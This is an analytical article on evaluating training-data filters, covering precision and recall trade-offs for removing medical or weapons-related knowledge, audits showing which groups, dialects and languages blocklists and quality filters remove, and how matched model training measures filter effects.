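The filter with the higher F1 can also be the worse one when two filters remove different units of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of small models, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier for whole documents had an F1 of 0.94 on a web test set, and their classifier for single tokens had an F1 of 0.89. Yet for the same loss of medical ability, the models trained on token-filtered data kept more of their ability in biology.

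This is probably because medical documents also contain a lot of non-medical text. When a filter removes a whole medical document, document-level F1 counts one correct removal and doesn't measure the non-medical text removed with it.

### Choosing recall over F1

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge and set their thresholds without regard to F1. They drew 50,000 documents at random from a corpus of educational web pages and had a language model label each one as medical or not. Because the sample was random, the scores on its test portion apply to the whole corpus, apart from any labeling errors.

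Glarou and Jaggi's classifier scores a random medical document higher than a random non-medical one 98% of the time (an AUROC of 0.98). At the threshold that maximised its F1, at 0.78, it would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. Glarou and Jaggi instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had taken out 20% of all tokens, which removed 99% of the medical documents at a precision of 0.45.

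They also needed a second set of documents, which they used at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A non-medical document in this set would damage the model by training it against useful material, so they took only the top-scoring documents, which gave a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
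| Maximises F1 | 85% | 72% | 0.78 |
| Used to filter the training data | 99% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Used to select text to train against | 51% | 94% | 0.66 |

The precision in the top row and the F1 scores in the other two are calculated from the figures that Glarou and Jaggi report. Both thresholds they used have a clearly lower F1 than the one they rejected, yet both are sensible choices. The same classifier made the errors in all three rows, but wrongly removing a text from the training data only loses some text, while wrongly selecting one for the other set trains the model in a way that harms its general ability.

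The table also shows that the extra recall came with many more wrong removals. For every 100 medical documents, the F1 threshold misses 15 and wrongly removes about 33 non-medical ones. The filter they used misses 1 and wrongly removes 121. It therefore makes 88 more wrong removals to avoid 14 misses, or about six for each miss avoided. The choice makes sense if letting a medical document through is more than about six times as bad as losing a non-medical one.

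At least for hazardous knowledge, the harm from a missed document may well depend on how many others the filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which a model quickly got better at predicting target text when even a few target documents passed the filter. Removing half of the documents on a dangerous technique may therefore achieve very little, because the other half teach the same thing, and most of the benefit would come from removing the last few. The cost rule can't represent this because it treats every document separately. A developer filtering hazardous knowledge should probably either aim for very high recall or not filter at all.

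Rathi and Radford found some support for aggressive filtering when they trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data with increasing shares of tokens removed. With enough scale, the more aggressive filters better separated medical abilities from other abilities. Their explanation is that a filter with a low threshold removes nearly all of the target content but only part of the other text, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from what remains. However, the filters with higher recall also lowered performance in both areas.

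Low precision can also sound worse than it is. In the worked example, 91% of the removed documents are harmless, but the filter keeps 95% of all harmless documents. A developer with more web text than they can use may reasonably care more about the second figure. How much the loss of the other 5% matters depends on what those documents contained.

### Which documents the errors fall on

The 49,750 wrong removals in the worked case could be spread evenly, so that every subject loses 5% of its harmless pages. But suppose the corpus contains 40,000 harmless pages about sexual health, and the filter removes all of them along with about 1% of the harmless pages on every other subject. The total is still 49,750, so accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are unchanged, but a model trained on the retained set would have none of those sexual health pages to learn from.

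The 100 misses could be just as concentrated. The model may learn little from misses scattered across many subjects, but if all 100 describe the same pathogen, the filter has removed nothing about that pathogen despite its 98% recall. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that they haven't tested how missed subdomains affect their method. They also note that the classifier that filtered their data helped define some of their evaluation sets, so the two may share blind spots.

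Combining different sources into one score hides the differences between them. In the three sets of candidates that Huang and colleagues used, the detector's precision ranged from 18% to 100%. Pooling the sets gave a precision of 41%, which looks mediocre but usable and was not close to the figure for any one set. The biology filters seem to have had a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that their strong and weak filters largely agreed about which scientific papers and web pages to remove, but disagreed about many of the StackExchange posts. A single precision figure for all the removed text would mostly reflect the papers and hide the errors on StackExchange.

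A developer can fix part of this by calculating the same scores separately for each source, topic or group of people a text is about, but only for the categories they thought to label in advance. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, recommends that developers evaluate safety filters with precision, recall, F1 and AUROC. It lists discrimination as a separate problem and gives the example of early versions of Perspective API, which rated comments as more toxic when they contained words like "Black", "Muslim" or "gay".

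## What have audits of removed text found?

Audits have repeatedly found that filters remove text about some people and subjects more often than text about others. Few audits checked whether the extra removals were mistakes. A higher removal rate for a group could mean that the filter misjudges harmless text about the group, or that more of the text mentioning the group is the kind the filter is meant to remove.

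### The pages C4's blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, from 2021, was one of the first detailed audits. It compared the versions of C4 with and without the word blocklist. By the paper's totals, the blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), which held about 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). The average removed page was therefore more than three times as long as the average retained one. A long page presumably has more chances to contain a listed word, so a blocklist like this one disproportionately removes long documents.

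The team took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by the words they contained. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The 31% pornography share only approximates the blocklist's precision. C4's makers also wanted to remove hateful and obscene text, and the auditors found clusters of hate speech but did not report their size. Clustering is also imprecise, so a sex education page can be grouped with pornography. Even so, hateful and obscene text would have to make up about another fifth of the removed set for half of the removals to be correct.

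The team then looked for 22 groups of identity terms, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "European", and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which in this case compares the removal rate of documents that contain a term with the removal rate of all documents:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{term})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

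The five terms with the highest values were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual", in that order. "European", "white", "straight" and "Christian" had the lowest. The values do not measure whether removals were correct. "Heterosexual" ranked above "homosexual", which suggests that part of the pattern comes from pages about sex, where all five terms appear.

The audit contains one check for error. The team read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or sexual. These percentages fit a sample of 50 for each word, which would make 11 and 18 documents. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating and were presumably removed because "same-sex" contains a listed word. With samples this small, the true shares could range from about 13% to 35%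 for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

This check shows that the blocklist removed harmless pages about gay people. It doesn't show that this happened more often than for other subjects, because the team didn't read removed pages about anything else. Most of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" were offensive or sexual, while the clusters suggest that most removed pages overall were not sexual. The blocklist may therefore have been right more often about the pages it was most likely to remove than about removed pages in general. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two figures come from different methods.

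### Unequal removal and unequal error

The relation between removal and error follows from the quantities used to calculate precision. If a filter has recall $r$ and wrong-removal rate $w$ for text about a group, and a share $b$ of that text is target content, it removes this share of the group's text:

$$\text{removal rate} = r\,b + w\,(1-b)$$

A removal rate can therefore be higher for one group because $b$ is higher, because $w$ is higher, or both. In the invented example below, the filter removes 2.9% of the text about group A and 5.5% of the text about group B. The last two columns show two possible explanations for the difference.

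| | Group A | Group B, if it appears in more target content | Group B, if the filter makes more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that is target content | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong-removal rate | 2% | 2% | 4.6% |
| Removal rate | 2.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Precision | 31% | 65% | 17% |

In the middle column, the filter is equally likely to remove harmless text about either group. In the last column, it is more than twice as likely to remove harmless text about group B as about the other group. Counting removals would show the same gap in both cases, but reading a sample of the removed text would easily distinguish them, because precision would be 65% in the middle column and 17% in the last.

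Unequal removal can matter even when the errors are equal, because a model trained on the retained set still has less text about group B. A developer can fix unequal errors with a better classifier, but even a perfect classifier would remove more text about a group that appears in more target content.

### Dialects of English

The largest gap in removal rates in the C4 audit was between dialects. The team classified each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data on race and ethnicity. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. In C4 itself, 97.8% of documents were white-aligned and 0.07% were African American English.

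A gap this wide would be hard to explain by target content alone. If the blocklist wrongly removed harmless pages at the same rate in both dialects, that rate could be at most 6.2%, the total removal rate for white-aligned pages. At least 38% of the African American English pages would then have to be target content.

The content of the documents helps explain that share. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect model to extract African American English from C4 and found that about 12% of the extracted documents overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. Three native speakers with training in linguistics then judged a sample of texts. Of the texts that had survived the blocklist, appeared human-written and had features of the dialect, they judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to generate. The share was higher before the blocklist ran, so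 the blocklist did remove some of the text its makers wanted to exclude. It also missed many texts whose writers had disguised a listed word with asterisks or a different spelling.

Together, the two audits make equal treatment less likely. If 28.9% of all the African American English pages that stayed in C4 were target content, about 94% of the pages the blocklist removed would also have to be target content for the wrong-removal rates to be equal. That seems too high for a filter that drops a whole page over one word. This is a rough calculation, and it relies on judgements from annotators who agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate.

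Their disagreement reflects the difficulty of defining an error. The blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* notes that people find the word less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. Removing a rap lyric that contains the word is correct if the filter is meant to keep the word out of a model's output, but it is an error if the filter is meant to remove abuse.

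The dialect model is also often wrong. The annotators found features of African American English in only 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The share fell at higher probabilities, to 23.0% of the texts above 0.9. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% removal rate is therefore an average over African American English and much other text, so the rate for the dialect itself could be higher or lower.

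Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of African American and white-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2, a large collection of lightly filtered web text. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American documents lower average scores, so they would be more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

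This test is probably weaker evidence about dialect than it appears. All the documents had a dialect probability of at least 0.8, but the annotators had found features of African American English in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. The African American documents were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters favour longer pages. Average scores also don't show what share of documents a filter would remove, because it removes only those on the wrong side of its threshold.

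A second test used transcripts of interviews with speakers of the dialect, along with tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts over the other two sources, and 12 favoured the tweets over the lyrics. The transcripts avoid the labelling problem, but this test had no white-aligned texts for comparison. It therefore shows that the kind of text strongly affects filtering, but does not establish how much the dialect itself does.

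### People named in the text

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at the people a page mentions instead of guessing who wrote it. They built a database of 10.8 million people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, with each person's gender, origin and occupation. They took five samples of about 102,820 English web pages each from an August 2024 release of Common Crawl and matched the names in the text to their database.

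Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. Western men accounted for two-thirds of these mentions, and women of all origins for 21.5%. The study uses "post-colonial" to mean, roughly, people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over the text that mentioned these people: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed. The last column, calculated from the others, gives women's share of the remaining mentions.

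| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
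| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality, curated web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. C4's list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men, and Profanity-check, a small open-source classifier, removed them at more than four times the rate for Western men. Perspective API may not fit this pattern, because its rates for post-colonial men and women were the same and the gap between Western women and men was only about four mentions per sample.

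Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm systematically makes women more underrepresented. They are right about the direction, but the change is small, as the last column shows. C4's list, which had the largest effect, lowered women's share of mentions by about 0.3 percentage points.

The quality filters had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The one that used curated web pages as its model of good text removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women, which raised women's share of the remaining mentions to 24.7%. Using this filter together with C4's word list would probably leave women with a higher share of mentions than in the unfiltered text.

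Stranisci and Hardmeier don't treat this as a side effect of removing harmful text, because the quality filters kept most of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged. The figure for the Wikipedia-based filter is 90.5% in their table and 93.5% in their text, but either supports the point. They are right that we can learn little about harm detection from the losses among men. But removing a mention has the same effect on the make-up of a corpus whichever filter does it.

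The occupations of the people named give the best clue to why the harm filters removed more mentions of women. For men, the most common occupations among removed mentions were nearly the same as in the unfiltered text: actor, writer, politician and singer. For Western women, the most common occupation among removed mentions was "pornographic actor", which was not in the top five before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five.

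At least some of the gap for Western women therefore comes from text the filter was meant to remove. A pornography filter will remove many mentions of pornographic actors, who were often women in this sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text is not necessarily bad. But a sentence about a pornographic actor isn't necessarily pornographic, and the filter could also remove a news report about a performer's lawsuit. The study has no labels for the removed sentences, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from pornography and how much from other text about performers.

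The three classifiers also disagreed about what to remove. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity-check flagged 2,155, but Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. Only one of the two flagged the other roughly 2,900 sentences, so a developer's choice of classifier determines most of what gets removed. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because the study used Dolma's classifier for hate speech, while Profanity-check detects profanity. If both had the same target, each of these sentences would be a wrong removal by one classifier or a miss by the other.

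The study covers only people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, and only when a page names them, so a page about "a nurse from Lagos" would not count. Wikidata also contains more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners, and this affects which names the researchers could match.

### Whose websites quality and language filters drop

Many websites have an "about" page on which the owners describe themselves. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected these pages from 10.3 million websites and used them to identify each site's topic and location, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and the roles that people gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "realtor". They then took another random page from each site and ran six quality filters and four filters designed to keep only English text on it.

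To compare filters that use different thresholds, Lucy and colleagues mostly looked at the effect of removing each filter's lowest-scoring 10% of pages. If a filter ignored who had made a page, every group would lose about 10%. A reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' websites and 24% from realtors'. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring 10%, the same filter kept 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites and 37% from game developers'.

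The filters gave high scores to different kinds of content depending on the text each used as its example of quality. Filters trained on pages linked from Reddit or cited by Wikipedia scored news sites highly, while the one trained on Wikipedia itself gave high scores to research, film and music. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality filters act partly as topic filters.

Nearly every filter preferred pages by individuals to pages by organisations, even within the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, which shows how a difference between groups can come from the format of their pages.

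The evidence that quality filters favour people with higher status is mixed. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* found that, among American school newspapers, such filters favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites this finding. On the wider web, Lucy and colleagues found that pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was small, and there was no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output.

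It is hard to define a wrong removal for a quality filter. A home inspector's page may be repetitive advertising that the developer doesn't want, or a clear explanation of how to spot damp. Auditors can count the filter's errors only if the developer has defined quality separately from the filter's score.

English filters have a much clearer target, and Lucy and colleagues found errors in them. All four gave low scores to pages from Asia, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. The researchers also read paragraphs that the filters had classed as not English. Some were in English but contained names of products, people or places from elsewhere. Others were in another language, often on pages that gave the same information twice. Removing the first kind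 is clearly a mistake, but removing the second is a mistake only if the developer wants multilingual pages. The study doesn't report how common each kind was.

The real gap may be wider, because Lucy and colleagues started with pages that one of the filters had already scored as probably English. They also tested each filter separately, but developers usually run several in sequence.

### Images and their captions

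The same questions arise for datasets of captioned images. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a common quality filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public collection. The filter uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image, and keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" were less likely to pass the CLIP filter than captions with other identity terms. This resembles the result for C4, even though CLIP uses no list of forbidden words. Hong and colleagues also ran commercial face-analysis software on about 11,000 images that each showed one face. The software classed 42.1% more images as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more after filtering. They call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that a filter removes a larger share of the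 groups that were already scarce.

The pattern doesn't hold for every group in their data. Images classed as white made up about two-thirds of single-face images but passed the filter less often than images classed as Latino or Black. Images classed as Asian passed least often. The face labels are also only estimates, made with software known to be less accurate for some groups.

Hong and colleagues note that some groups may appear more often on websites with good captions, which would raise their pass rate even with an unbiased filter. Similarly, a group's lower pass rate could mean that more of its captions were poor.

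Language is the clearest case of likely filter error. The filter kept 48% of English captions, compared with 30% of all captions. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it can give an accurate Thai caption a low score. However, Hong and colleagues didn't test how many of the rejected captions were accurate.

Hong and colleagues found sexual text that a filter had missed, and most removal audits don't look for such misses. DataComp's makers had already run a filter to remove sexual text. Hong and colleagues still found 211 sexually explicit captions among the roughly 400,000 image-text pairs whose websites they could categorise, and 11 of the 211 also passed the CLIP filter. They estimate that the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs contains at least 6.3 million such captions.

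*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measured errors directly in three classifiers for sexual images and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even when the women were doing everyday activities. The flagged images were harmless, so the gap can't be due to women appearing more often in pornography. The classifiers also made more errors on people with lighter skin and on younger people, so the errors did not simply fall on socially disadvantaged groups.

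The finding makes it more plausible that text filters also make more errors about women, but image classifiers respond to skin and clothing rather than words. We can't use the finding to estimate how much of the gap Stranisci and Hardmeier reported comes from errors.

### Which audits measured wrong removals

| Audit | Groups compared | Evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* | Identity terms, dialects | Hand check of removed pages for two terms, with no comparison group |
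| Lucy and colleagues | Topics, roles, regions | Examples of English text classed as another language, with no rate |
| Deas and colleagues | Dialects | Human judgements of African American English, but no wrong-removal rate by dialect |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Gender and origin of people named | Occupations of the people in removed text, but no labels |
| Hong and colleagues | Identity terms, gender, age, race, language | A count of sexual captions the filters missed |
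| Leu and colleagues | Gender, skin tone, age | Error rates for each group |

None of the text audits in the table compared wrong-removal rates between groups. Stranisci and colleagues later added human judgements on whether to keep or remove 500 sentences. The missing comparison would take little extra work, because an audit that knows each group's removal rate needs only the precision for each group as well. When target content is rare, the wrong-removal rate is approximately

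$$w \approx \text{removal rate} \times (1 - \text{precision})$$

C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The list treated harmless mentions equally only if the share of removals that were mistakes was about 55% as large for women as for men. For example, if 80% of the removed mentions of men were mistakes, about 44% of the removed mentions of women would have to be mistakes. Reading 200 randomly chosen removed mentions from each group would be enough to detect a difference that large.

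## Can the trained model show whether the filter was right?

A trained model gives fairly good evidence about the target content a filter missed, but much weaker evidence about the text the filter removed by mistake. There is still a strong case for relying on the model, because the purpose of a filter is to produce a model that lacks some unwanted ability and keeps its other abilities. If the model turns out that way, there seems to be little reason to care how the filter sorted individual web pages.

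Document labels are only a proxy for that goal. A person can tell whether a page is about virology, but not how much a model would learn from it. Removing the thousandth copy of a textbook explanation may change nothing, while a harmless-looking page may supply a fact the model was missing. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their own classifier has this problem. They wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, but the classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, and the two only partly overlap. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from snippets of French quoted in English pages. A filter that kept those pages because they were in English would have made no errors by its labels, but the model would still have learned some French.

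### How to compare matched models

The filtered and unfiltered models should differ only in their data, so the developer trains both with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens. The developer then tests both on the target ability, on neighbouring subjects where wrong removals are most likely to do damage (ordinary biology, for a bioweapons filter), and on unrelated abilities such as coding. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, a low score on the target ability might just mean that the filtered model is weak at everything.

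Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the developer has to make up for the lost text. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger initial pool to match the number of examples in the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the retained text. For the last phase of training with their weak filter, they also replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. These comparisons therefore measure the effect of replacing the removed text, not of removing it alone. A developer with no spare text might see larger losses.

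Raw scores can mislead when a model can guess. Chen and colleagues tested their models on WMDP, a public set of four-option questions about knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. To express the change, they calculated how much of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing remained:

$$\text{ability kept} = \frac{\text{filtered} - \text{chance}}{\text{unfiltered} - \text{chance}} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

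The filter lowered the score by only 2.9 points, but that was a third of the measured ability. Each score has a reported margin of ±0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the true reduction in ability could be from about 22% to 44%.

### Three experiments that removed knowledge

All three experiments lowered the target ability, but by very different amounts. Chen and colleagues got the one-third reduction at the threshold they selected, and found no significant drop on chemistry and biology questions, general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics. The mathematics results were noisy, and at some thresholds filtering seemed to help.

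O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens each. They first had to fix the biology part of the WMDP test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it. They showed three other models only the answer options, without the questions, and all three still picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. They dropped those, which left 868. They also made a second version that hides the options, in which the model assigns a probability to each answer separately.

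The table shows the scores for every tested combination of the blocklist alone and the two-stage filter. The last column gives the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
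| Blocklist | Two-stage (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter removed much of the model's target knowledge without clearly hurting its performance elsewhere. The measured loss depends on the test. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the strong filter removed 42% of the measured ability when the questions included answer options and all of it when they didn't. Perhaps a model can use the options to rule out some wrong answers without knowledge of the subject, even after the easiest questions are removed.

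The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter removed exam questions that served as practice, which would have made them worse at taking tests but no less knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the biology test and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model almost certainly did know less.

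Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from smaller models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) and found the largest effects. They compared a filter that drops whole documents with two that work on single tokens. One token filter, "loss masking", keeps medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaces each of these tokens with a blank marker.

The damage was measured by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest models, filtering documents was equivalent to cutting training computation to about a thirtieth, and replacing tokens was equivalent to cutting it to less than a seven-thousandth. Both effects grew with model size.

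The multiple-choice tests showed a much smaller difference between the filters. On two medical exams, all the filtered models scored around chance, although the token-filtered models did worse on one of them. The difference was clearer in free answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled but recognisably medical answer about undercooked meat and toxins in food. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

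Whole documents seem to be the wrong unit for filtering medical text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in them were medical. The rest of the corpus also contained scattered medical text, and only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves some medical text behind. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

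All three experiments removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their result applies to filters for toxic language, because a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact.

### Does a more accurate classifier make a better filter?

Developers could skip most of the training if a filter's accuracy on a labelled test set reliably predicted how the trained model would turn out. Rathi and Radford found that it does so fairly well in their setting. They built six token classifiers, with F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.89, and used each one to filter the same corpus. Each removed exactly 20% of the tokens, so that none could look better by removing more. Models trained on text filtered by the more accurate classifiers generally lost more medical ability for a given loss in other areas.

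They also flipped a random share of their best classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect. This suggests that the last few points of accuracy are worth pursuing. But random errors let through a little text on every medical topic, while a real classifier may miss text mostly on a few topics.

Good labels take a lot of work to produce, so it is useful to know how accurate they need to be. Labelling single tokens by hand would be impractical. Rathi and Radford instead used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of components. They picked out 600 that respond to medical content and labelled tokens by which of these components they activated. They then tried a simpler method, giving every token the label of the document or sentence around it. Token classifiers trained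 on these cruder labels made only slightly worse filters.

In another test, they trained a large classifier on labels from a small, weak one. The large classifier did better than the small one at labelling tokens but worse at labelling documents. So a developer with poor labels may get better results from a token filter, at least for a subject like medicine that has its own vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues found a case where the test score was misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, had an F1 of 0.96, slightly above that of the small trained model they eventually chose. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried adding it as a second step after the small model. A model pretrained on the data filtered this way had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Using a list of dangerous names as the second step instead made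 no consistent difference. They could not have learned this from the F1 scores, and it is probably the best argument in any of these studies for training the models.

Differences between the studies help reconcile these results. Rathi and Radford took their test documents from the same educational web corpus they later filtered. Chen and colleagues tested on answers that a language model had written to exam questions, and they suspect that real web pages were too different from these answers. They also suggest that written instructions may not capture what counts as harmful as well as labelled examples do. Sonnet's F1 was for Sonnet working alone on the whole test set. As a second step, it presumably judged only the documents that the small model had already flagged, which is a harder task.

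Accuracy seems to be a useful guide when the test set resembles the corpus and the filters remove the same unit and the same amount of text. Otherwise, it can rank filters in the wrong order, as it did with Rathi and Radford's document and token classifiers.

### Quality filters are a different case

The link between labels and results looks much weaker for quality filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens. The lightest filter required only a few common English words and kept about half the text. The heaviest was the full process used to build the open corpus DCLM-Baseline, and it kept 2.1%. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on each version, often repeating the data many times, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other datasets.

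The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when training used little computation and the best results when it used the most. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did well when trained on unfiltered text, however long it trained, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with it than with any of the filtered versions.

Mohri and colleagues then took extra web pages, shuffled the words in each one into random order and mixed them into the training data. A human labeller would reject every one of these pages, but adding them improved the 330-million-parameter model except when they outnumbered the original pages eight to one. The researchers expect that with more training the model would have improved there too. A shuffled page still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together.

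Developers still have reason to filter for quality. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their full pool of 240 trillion tokens without filtering could become the best option at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Raffel (2026), in *Updates, April 2026*, estimates that a training run of that size would take a few hundred years on 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and concludes that filtering clearly matters for any realistic budget. Raffel has built filters, having helped create C4, but the arithmetic is sound. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* also found that training on a heavily filtered dataset for up to ten passes can work better than a single pass through a dataset ten times larger. This is consistent with the findings of Mohri and colleagues, who let models repeat the unfiltered data as well as the filtered data.

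Accuracy is more informative about a medical filter than about a quality filter, probably because the labels match the test of the trained model more closely. "Medical" means nearly the same thing in both, so a classifier that finds more medical text will usually leave the model with less medical ability. For a quality filter, the labels usually record whether a page resembles some admired source, while the test measures general ability, to which almost any page might contribute a little.

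The other reason is that a quality filter mainly saves computation. It keeps a model from using its limited training on poor pages, and this benefit shrinks as the developer is able to train for longer. A hazard filter is meant to keep knowledge out of the model however long it trains. More training doesn't make a missed document less harmful, and may help the model learn more from it.

### What the model's scores leave out

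Most of the web documents that O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed probably should have been kept, yet the model's general scores barely changed. This supports the view that wrong removals often do little harm, at least to the abilities those tests measure, and especially when other text replaces what was removed.

But the tests are too coarse to detect the loss of a whole subject. One of the four, MMLU, is a set of exam questions on 57 topics. Suppose a filter removed everything about one topic, and the model's score on it fell from 50% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. If every topic counted equally, the MMLU score would fall by about 0.4 points and the average of the four tests by about 0.1. O'Brien and colleagues report the same unfiltered model's MMLU score as 44.9% in one table and 45.7% in another, which is a bigger difference than losing the topic would make. Many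 subjects aren't on the test at all, so a model would lose no marks for never having seen a page like the health department's on where to get tested for infections.

Developers can test neighbouring subjects separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did for high-school and college biology. This works well for expected errors, but some of their classifier's mistakes, such as the basketball tournament and the French translation exercises, had nothing to do with biology, and nobody would have thought to test for them. O'Brien and colleagues also note that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture.

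Some tests leave out the same kinds of text that the filters remove. One of the three datasets that Mohri and colleagues used to measure prediction was the English part of C4, presumably in its usual form, which excludes pages containing any word on a blocklist. A model could be very bad at predicting pages like those and still do well on C4.

It is also hard to know which differences are real, because O'Brien and colleagues list one model for each combination of filters, and their table can't show how much the scores would vary if they trained the same model twice. The weak filter appears to have improved general ability by 1.8 points. Almost all of that gain comes from one reading test, LAMBADA, on which the unfiltered model scored 47.1% and the filtered one 54.1%. Elsewhere the paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.9%, which would eliminate most of the improvement. Which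 filter worked better also depends on the biology test. The weak-filter model scored lower with the answer options shown and the strong-filter model scored lower with them hidden, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

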